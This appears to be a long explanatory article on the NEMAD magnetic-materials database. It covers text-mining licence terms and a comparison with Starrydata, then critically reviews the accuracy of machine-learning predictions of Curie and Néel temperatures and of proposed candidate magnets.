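### Who owns a Curie temperature?

Copyright protects the way an author expresses a fact, but not the fact itself. In 1991, the US Supreme Court ruled that a telephone company couldn't use copyright to stop a rival from copying the names and numbers in its directory. Similarly, the wording of a paragraph about cobalt ferrite belongs to its author or publisher, but anyone may report that the material has a Curie temperature of 793 K. Publishing a table of numbers read from a graph in an article normally wouldn't require permission, though republishing the graph itself normally would.

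The way the team got the facts is harder to assess, because a program has to copy whole articles before it can extract anything from them. Zhang and colleagues used Elsevier's text-mining interface, and Itani and colleagues downloaded articles with authenticated requests, which included a key identifying the program to the publisher. This kind of access comes with a contract, which can restrict uses that copyright law would allow.

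When Elsevier opened its interface to researchers at subscribing universities in early 2014, it set these main conditions:

- Researchers could publish their results only under a license for non-commercial use.
- They could quote at most 200 characters of the original text at a time.
- They had to link to the original article.
- They could download up to 10,000 articles a week, a limit that Elsevier called provisional.

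At that rate, the 22,120 articles for the first database would have taken a little over two weeks, and 40,000 would have taken four.

NEMAD fits the middle two conditions well, since it publishes values instead of passages and gives a DOI for each source. A column with the source sentence for each value would improve the database, because users could check many entries without opening the paper. These sentences would often stay under the limit, as the invented one from earlier about the Curie temperatures of two ferrites has 85 characters.

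The non-commercial condition is more awkward for a database meant to help find better magnets, because magnet manufacturers are among its most obvious users. If the condition applied to NEMAD, they might need separate permission to use the database in product development.

Elsevier's terms may well have changed since 2014. Its ScienceDirect website now has a notice reserving the company's rights over text and data mining, AI training and similar technologies. It is unclear how the terms in force in December 2026 would apply to a project like NEMAD, and universities also negotiate their own contracts. The 2014 conditions came long before researchers began sending whole articles to another company's language model, as the NEMAD team did with GPT-4o. A group planning a similar project should ask its library about that step in particular.

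Itani and colleagues also took a legal risk earlier, when they collected the DOIs by scraping journal websites, which many publishers' terms forbid. A new project could avoid this risk by getting its DOIs from Crossref, which lets anyone search its records with a program.

In the European Union, by contrast, a 2019 directive requires member states to let research organizations mine any material they can lawfully access, and publishers can't remove that right by contract. But the EU also gives database makers a separate right to stop others from copying substantial parts of their databases, even when the contents are plain facts. That right covers only makers based in Europe, so it wouldn't protect NEMAD.

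### How Starrydata does it

Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) runs Starrydata, where Katsura and colleagues use human curators to maintain a collection of measurements from published plots. The project redesigned its website in August 2026. According to NIMS's *Starrydata* site, the collection has more than 200,000 curves. That number can't be compared directly with NEMAD's 67,573 entries, because a curve may show one property at dozens of temperatures, while an entry lists several properties with one value each.

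The two projects differ most in how users can get and cite the data.

| | NEMAD | Starrydata |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Look up materials and their properties | Search by composition, interactive plots |
| Bulk data | Outside groups have it; route unclear | CSV files, updated daily |
| Fixed versions | Unclear | Snapshots with their own DOIs |
| Organization | One row per composition and source | Separate records for papers, samples and curves |
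| Instructions | List of fields in the 2024 description | Manual and a specification of the data format |

NIMS also invites visitors to "register, search, and download data". "Register" could mean opening an account or entering new measurements, so it's unclear from this wording whether downloading requires an account.

NEMAD is available both as daily files and as snapshots. Researchers can get the newest measurements from the latest daily file, and when they publish a result they can cite a snapshot, which won't change.

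Separate records for each sample would also help with magnets, because two heat treatments of the same alloy could each have their own record and curves.

NEMAD's users can make up for some of this by saving the exact file they worked from, keeping the DOI column, and reporting the download date and the number of rows. If the license allows it, they can also publish that file with their results.

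## How well do the data serve those who train models on them?

The NEMAD team built the database mainly to train machine-learning models. These models take a chemical formula and estimate whether the material is magnetic and at what temperature it loses its magnetic order. The team has trained such models on both releases, and at least four other groups have trained their own. The predictions are fairly good for compositions that resemble those in the database but much worse for unfamiliar ones, which is a problem when searching for new magnets.

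### How a formula becomes numbers

A model can't use the text "Co₂MnSi" directly. Itani and colleagues first convert each formula into element shares, as in the earlier manganite example:

*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / *N*

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of atoms of element *i* in the formula, and *N* is the total number of atoms. The 2024 release covers 84 elements, so every material has a list of 84 shares, most of them zero. The program then uses the shares as weights to calculate averages. The table shows these calculations for Co₂MnSi, a magnetic alloy that also appears in the team's predictions.

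| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cobalt | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Share of manganese | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Share of silicon | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Average atomic number | 0.50 × 27 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.25 × 14 | 23.25 |
| Iron, cobalt and nickel together | 0 + 0.50 + 0 | 0.50 |
| Rare earths together | – | 0 |
| Stoichiometry norm | √(0.50² + 0.25² + 0.25²) | 0.61 |
| Entropy | −(0.50 ln 0.50 + 2 × 0.25 ln 0.25) | 1.04 |

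The last two features, the norm and the entropy, measure how evenly the atoms are divided among the elements. A pure element has a norm of 1 and an entropy of 0. As the mixture becomes more even, the norm falls and the entropy rises. The program also averages the atomic weight, the magnetic moment, the electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons) and the position in the periodic table.

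None of these numbers depends on how the atoms are arranged, so graphite and diamond would get identical lists, as would an alloy before and after heat treatment.

### Sorting magnets from non-magnets

The team classified materials with a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts materials with a series of yes/no tests, such as whether iron makes up more than 30% of the atoms. The trees differ because each one trains on a different random sample of the data. The forest assigns each material the class predicted by the most trees.

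The team combined NEMAD materials with non-magnetic ones from the Materials Project. They trained the forest on 60% of this set, used 20% to choose the settings and kept the last 20% for the test. The forest classified 90% of the test materials correctly. Always giving the most common answer would have been right about 40% of the time.

| Class (2024 test set) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
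| Ferromagnetic | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Antiferromagnetic | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Non-magnetic | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Recall is the share of each class that the forest classified correctly. It missed about one in four antiferromagnets, which Itani and colleagues suggest is because it was trained on too few examples of them.

The non-magnetic materials may have been too easy to recognize. The Materials Project calculates the properties of crystals in which every atom has a definite place, so its formulas mostly have small whole numbers. NEMAD is full of mixtures such as La₀.₇Sr₀.₃MnO₃. A model could therefore get some answers right by learning which database a formula came from. Itani and colleagues don't describe a test for this. One test would be to add non-magnetic mixtures from experimental papers.

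### How far off are the predicted temperatures?

To predict Curie and Néel temperatures, the team compared a random forest, XGBoost and a model that averages the predictions of 30 neural networks. XGBoost did best for both temperatures in 2024. It builds its trees one after another, and each new tree predicts the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose the estimate for a compound so far is 700 K and the measured value is 985 K. The program trains the next tree to predict the missing 285 K, then adds 8% of that correction, or about 23 K, to the estimate. Hundreds of these steps produce the final estimate.

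The team reports two main scores. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and measured temperatures. The other score is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a measured temperature, *ŷ* is the prediction for it and *ȳ* is the average of all the measured temperatures. Perfect predictions give an *R*² of 1. Guessing the average for every material gives 0.

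*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* repeats the team's 2025 accuracy and *R*² values. Schoener and colleagues use the corresponding mean errors as the baseline for their own models.

| | 2024 release | 2025 release |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Curie temperature, *R*² | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Curie temperature, mean error | 62 K | 56 K |
| Néel temperature, *R*² | 0.85 | 0.83 |
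| Néel temperature, mean error | 32 K | 38 K |

The test materials changed along with the training materials, and the scores depend on both, so the larger database may not be why the Curie scores improved and the Néel scores got worse.

For their 2024 results, Itani and colleagues trained each Curie temperature model twice, once on all 11,923 ferromagnetic compositions and once on a "balanced" set of 8,249, made by randomly removing some of the materials with Curie temperatures below 300 K. With the balanced set, the random forest's *R*² rose from 0.80 to 0.83, although its mean error also rose slightly, from 70 K to 72 K. *R*² rose because the temperatures in the balanced test set were more spread out, so the forest's predictions, though no more accurate, looked better compared with guessing the average.

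XGBoost did improve a little on the balanced set. Its mean error fell from 66 K to 62 K, and its *R*² rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The team reported 0.86 as its main result. The increase in *R*² is six times the change between the two releases. It is unclear whether the team balanced the 2025 data in the same way. A fair comparison would test both generations of models on the same set of materials, which neither had trained on.

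Balancing had a good purpose, though, because on the full data all three models underestimated Curie temperatures above 500 K, and engineers want materials in that range.

*Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning* (Abedi Orang, Alaei and Oganov, 2025) lists the errors of older models. One by Nelson and Sanvito had a mean error of 57 K after training on only about 2,500 compounds, and one by Jung and colleagues had an error of about 41 K after training on 35,000. These models also had different test sets, so the errors can't be used to rank the databases. But there is no sign in them that NEMAD's size has made Curie temperatures much easier to predict.

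### Does the model know the material already?

A random split can make a test too easy. In the invented series of lanthanum strontium manganites, the sample with *x* = 0.2 has a Curie temperature of 305 K and the sample with *x* = 0.4 has one of 370 K. If both are in the training data and *x* = 0.3 is in the test, a model can predict the midpoint, 337.5 K, and be only 27.5 K off without having learned anything about magnetism that would help with other families of materials.

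Predicting a test record is even easier when its composition is also in the training data. Mahata and Priefer measured this effect on their 1,736 NEMAD records with both a Curie temperature and a coercivity. In an ordinary random split, 172 of the 348 test records had a composition that was also in the training data. They then kept all records of the same composition on one side of the split, and repeated this with 20 different splits.

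| How they chose the test records | Curie *R*² | Curie mean error | Coercivity *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with labels for the type of magnet | 0.739 | 83 K | 0.671 |
| At random, composition only | 0.714 | 93 K | 0.650 |
| Whole compositions held out | 0.601 | 114 K | 0.589 |

(The coercivity scores are for its logarithm, because the values differ so widely.)

The held-out scores are averages across splits. The Curie *R*² ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 depending on the split, so a single split is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. The model still learned something useful, since its mean error was about half the 231 K that would result from guessing the average Curie temperature every time.

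Exact repeats don't inflate the NEMAD team's 2024 scores, because the team reduced its data to distinct compositions before training. Closely related compounds, such as the manganites, can still raise those scores, as well as Mahata and Priefer's held-out scores. Mahata and Priefer cite a study of superconductors in which *R*² fell from 0.87 to 0.30 when whole chemical families were held out.

Other users of NEMAD found similar drops in accuracy. *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials* trained Extra Trees, a variant of the random forest, on the 2024 release. The model had an *R*² of 0.87 and a mean error of 51 K on NEMAD's own data, but about 0.71 and about 91 K on an outside collection of Curie temperatures.

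The same study sorted the materials into four chemical groups and trained a separate model on each. The *R*² was 0.80 for the group dominated by iron and cobalt metals, but only 0.58 for oxides and 0.38 for a small group rich in carbon and phosphorus. In many oxides, the magnetic atoms influence each other through the oxygen atoms between them, so a lot depends on the geometry of the crystal, which the formula leaves out. The study then excluded the two difficult groups and described the resulting *R*² of 0.85 as an improvement, although the original model had reached 0.87 with all the materials.

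Burganova and colleagues trained models on 3,942 compounds with Néel temperatures and got an *R*² of 0.73 with a mean error of 43 K. They also measured the chemical distance between each test compound and its nearest neighbor in the training data. For the most distant 4% or so, the *R*² was only 0.12 and the mean error was 69 K. That group contained only a few dozen compounds, so the exact figures are uncertain, but one would expect predictions to be worse for compounds less like those in the training data.

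Their results include another example of how misleading *R*² can be. A separate model for oxides had a higher *R*² than the general model, 0.76 against 0.73, and they write that it did slightly better, but its mean error was 54 K, which is 11 K higher than the general model's.

### Extraction errors or different samples?

Two entries for the same composition can disagree because of an extraction error or because the samples differed. A model trained only on formulas can't predict the difference in either case, so both causes limit its accuracy.

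Mahata and Priefer's 164 repeated compositions give a rough idea of that limit. If a composition has two records separated by the typical 42 K, the best possible single prediction is halfway between them, 21 K from each. That is less than a fifth of the 114 K average error for held-out compositions, so most of the error must come from causes other than disagreement between records, such as missing structural information and too few similar examples.

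For coercivity, the typical span is a factor of 4.2, so the halfway prediction is off by a factor of about 2. The model's average error is a factor of 3.9. On a logarithmic scale, disagreement between records makes up about half of that error, so a better model has much less room to improve the predictions.

This estimate assumes that the repeated compositions are typical. They may not be, because researchers most often return to materials whose properties they can change by processing.

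Differences in processing can easily account for a large spread in coercivity, so the spread doesn't imply that the language model made errors. The elements that most influenced Mahata and Priefer's coercivity predictions were samarium and neodymium, which are typical of strong permanent magnets, and phosphorus and boron, which are common in soft magnetic alloys without a regular crystal structure. Mahata and Priefer conclude that their prediction model was partly recognizing families of materials. Although it could distinguish a permanent magnet from a transformer core, it had no way to distinguish two heat treatments of the same alloy.

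Curie temperatures depend less on processing, so a gap of 42 K looks more suspicious, though published values can differ by nearly as much without any automatic extraction. For the alloy Co₂MnAl, *Half-metallic compositional ranges for selected Heusler alloys* (Zarkevich, Singh and colleagues, 2020) lists a measured Curie temperature of 693 K. *First-principles study of exchange stiffness constant of half-metallic Heusler alloys Co2MnZ* (2024) cites an experiment that found 726 K.

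The only reliable way to separate the two causes is to read the papers. Someone with the full database could follow the DOIs for the hundred compositions with the largest disagreements and count how many of those disagreements are in the papers themselves. This would probably take a day or two.

Abedi Orang and colleagues found many wrong entries in Court and Cole's 2018 database, so they assembled a new set of 2,504 compounds by checking several sources by hand. With the same type of model, *R*² rose from 0.66 on the uncorrected data to 0.87 on the checked data, even though the checked set was smaller.

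The comparison exaggerates how much the model improved. When a test set contains wrong temperatures, a correct prediction counts as an error, so cleaning the test set raises the score even if the model stays the same. NEMAD should also gain less from such a cleanup, since its team reported 97% precision for the 2024 release. Still, 2,504 checked compounds were enough to match the *R*² of a model trained on a much larger, automatically compiled database. A group with limited time might do better to check the entries it needs than to collect more.

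### Adding the crystal structure

The NEMAD team added two structural features, the crystal system and the space group, each encoded as a number. On the 5,176 ferromagnetic entries that had both, XGBoost reached a mean error of 52 K, compared with 62 K for composition alone. The *R*² was 0.86 in both cases. The two models had different test sets, so it is hard to say how much the structure helped. Burganova and colleagues found no measurable benefit from adding structural information to their own models.

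These are crude descriptions of a crystal. Space group numbers are labels rather than quantities, and they don't give the distance between two iron atoms.

Schoener and colleagues instead trained graph neural networks on the full crystal structures that they had matched to NEMAD entries. Such a network represents each atom as a list of numbers and labels each connection between neighboring atoms with the distance between them. It updates every atom's list three times, using the lists of its neighbors, then averages the lists and predicts a temperature from the average.

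| Training data | Curie mean error | Néel mean error | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEMAD, composition-based models | 56 K | 38 K | 90% |
| Structures matched by formula | 44.7 K | 28.9 K | 93% |
| Structures matched by formula and space group | 37.3 K | 22.6 K | 95% |

The improvement is large and physically plausible, since magnetic interactions depend strongly on the distances and angles between atoms. But part of it may come from the change in materials, because matching removes compositions with no known structure, and these probably include many of the irregular alloys.

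Test data may also have leaked into the training data. Several crystal structures can match the same NEMAD entry, for example when different laboratories have measured the same compound. If one of these structures went into the training data and another into the test data, the network would be tested on a compound it had already been trained on. Schoener and colleagues don't say whether their split kept such structures together.

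They also tested the models that predict Néel temperature on MAGNDATA, a hand-curated database, and the median error was similar to the mean error in their own tests. This is encouraging, but a median doesn't reflect the size of the worst errors, and they don't mention removing compounds that were also in the training data.

### The 25 and 13 candidates

In 2024, the NEMAD team used its models to search the Materials Project for promising magnets. It removed the materials already in NEMAD and kept those for which its classifier agreed with the Materials Project's magnetic label, which left 602 ferromagnets and 237 antiferromagnets. Its transition-temperature models then predicted Curie temperatures above 500 K for 62 of the ferromagnets and Néel temperatures above 100 K for 19 of the antiferromagnets.

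The team's 2025 summary lists fewer candidates, with 25 ferromagnets and 13 antiferromagnets above the same temperatures. This may be because the larger database already contained some of the earlier candidates. The team may also have changed its selection rules.

These 38 compounds are predictions for materials in another database, not extracted entries. No laboratory appears to have published measurements to test any of them. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*, a review from October 2026, still calls them candidates.

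A Curie temperature above 500 K is also only one requirement for a useful permanent magnet. The material must have a strong magnetization and a high coercivity, and the models predict neither. The 2024 list includes LiFeRh₂ and Fe₃PdN, but replacing rare earths with rhodium or palladium would not lower the cost of a motor.

### Were some of the candidates already known?

The 2024 list includes several Heusler alloys that physicists had measured long before. Heusler alloys are a large family of ordered compounds of three elements, many of them ferromagnetic. The table compares the team's predictions with the measured values that Zarkevich and colleagues list. For Co₂MnAl, it also gives the second measurement mentioned earlier.

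| Compound | Measured (K) | XGBoost (K) | Neural networks (K) | Random forest (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co₂MnSi | 985 | 991 | 823 | 662 |
| Co₂MnGe | 905 | 900 | 767 | 803 |
| Co₂MnSn | 829 | 798 | 802 | 767 |
| Co₂MnAl | 693 or 726 | 757 | 805 | 700 |

Itani and colleagues describe the list as "yet to be verified by experiments", which is wrong for these four. The team had removed materials already in NEMAD, so either these four were missing from the database or the program failed to recognize them.

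They could easily have been missing, given the 2024 release's reliance on Elsevier journals and XML files.

It is also plausible that these compounds were not recognized. The Materials Project writes the silicon compound as MnCo₂Si, but physicists usually write Co₂MnSi, and a letter-by-letter comparison would not match the two. Comparing the proportions of the elements would have avoided this.

If the compounds were missing, XGBoost predicted three Curie temperatures to within about 30 K without training on them, an impressive result for an accidental test. Similar compounds in the training data, such as alloys with a little iron in place of manganese, may have helped. If the program instead failed to match the formulas, XGBoost may have trained on those same temperatures, and the close agreement is very weak evidence of its accuracy.

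A random forest usually predicts a value fairly close to the right one for a material it trained on, but this one's prediction for Co₂MnSi was 323 K too low, which suggests that the compound wasn't in its training data. However, the forest trained on only 60% of the materials, so Co₂MnSi could have been in NEMAD but in the other 40%. Searching the 2024 release for the four compounds would settle the question.

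### Searching for frustrated magnets and soft alloys

Burganova and colleagues ran into the same problem when they searched about 67,000 Materials Project compounds for frustrated magnets. They predicted the Curie-Weiss temperature Θ and the Néel temperature *T*<sub>N</sub> separately, using ten models for each. They then ranked the compounds by a cautious version of the frustration ratio:

*f* = (|Θ| − *σ*<sub>Θ</sub>) / (*T*<sub>N</sub> + *σ*<sub>N</sub>)

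Each *σ* measures how much the ten models disagree. More disagreement lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so a compound gets a high score only if the models agree that it is frustrated.

The search produced 20 candidates, and at least three were already known to be frustrated. The best match was a barium chromium sulfide, Ba(Cr₅S₈)₂, for which the models predicted a Θ of −636 K and a *T*<sub>N</sub> of 55.8 K, and experimenters had measured −650 K and 63 K. Burganova and colleagues say they had removed all of NEMAD's compositions before the search, so the sulfide was apparently not in the database. Its measurements were published in 2010 in the *Journal of Solid State Chemistry*, an Elsevier journal, so the choice of publisher can't explain its absence. The keyword search or the language model may have missed the paper, or the formulas may not have matched.

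The predictions agree less well with measurements for another known compound, Sr₂ScOsO₆. The paper's comparison table lists the same measured temperatures for it as for Sr₂YOsO₆, apparently by mistake, but the table's relative errors imply measured values of about 92 K for *T*<sub>N</sub> and −606 K for Θ. The models predicted 45.5 K and −385 K. Both predictions were much too close to zero, but the errors partly canceled in the ratio, so the compound was still classified as frustrated. The predictions are accurate enough to help choose which compounds to test, but not to replace the measurements.

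Burganova and colleagues found no relevant magnetic literature for nine of the 20 candidates. Six of these nine are closely related oxides of strontium, calcium, titanium and manganese, so a laboratory could test the idea by making one or two of them.

Mahata and Priefer looked for soft magnetic alloys, which need a low coercivity. They generated 20,000 mixtures of iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese, aluminum and silicon and predicted the Curie temperature and coercivity of each. Eleven had predicted values above 1,000 K and below 100 oersted, respectively. But none of the eleven met both limits once Mahata and Priefer allowed for the 90% margins of error, which were ±277 K for Curie temperature and a factor of 16 for coercivity. When they lowered the temperature limit to 600 K, 127 mixtures passed, and the top-ranked one was about half iron and a quarter cobalt.

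The NEMAD team didn't apply a margin like this to its 2024 candidates. With a margin of 277 K, a compound would need a predicted Curie temperature of at least 777 K for its actual one to be fairly likely to reach 500 K. Of the 22 ferromagnets in the team's main table, nine have XGBoost predictions that high, and three of those are the cobalt-manganese alloys with silicon, germanium and tin that physicists had already measured. The margin is probably too wide for the team's own models, which had several times as much training data. Even so, a laboratory with time to make only a few compounds should check which candidates have already been measured, then start with those that have the highest predictions among the rest.
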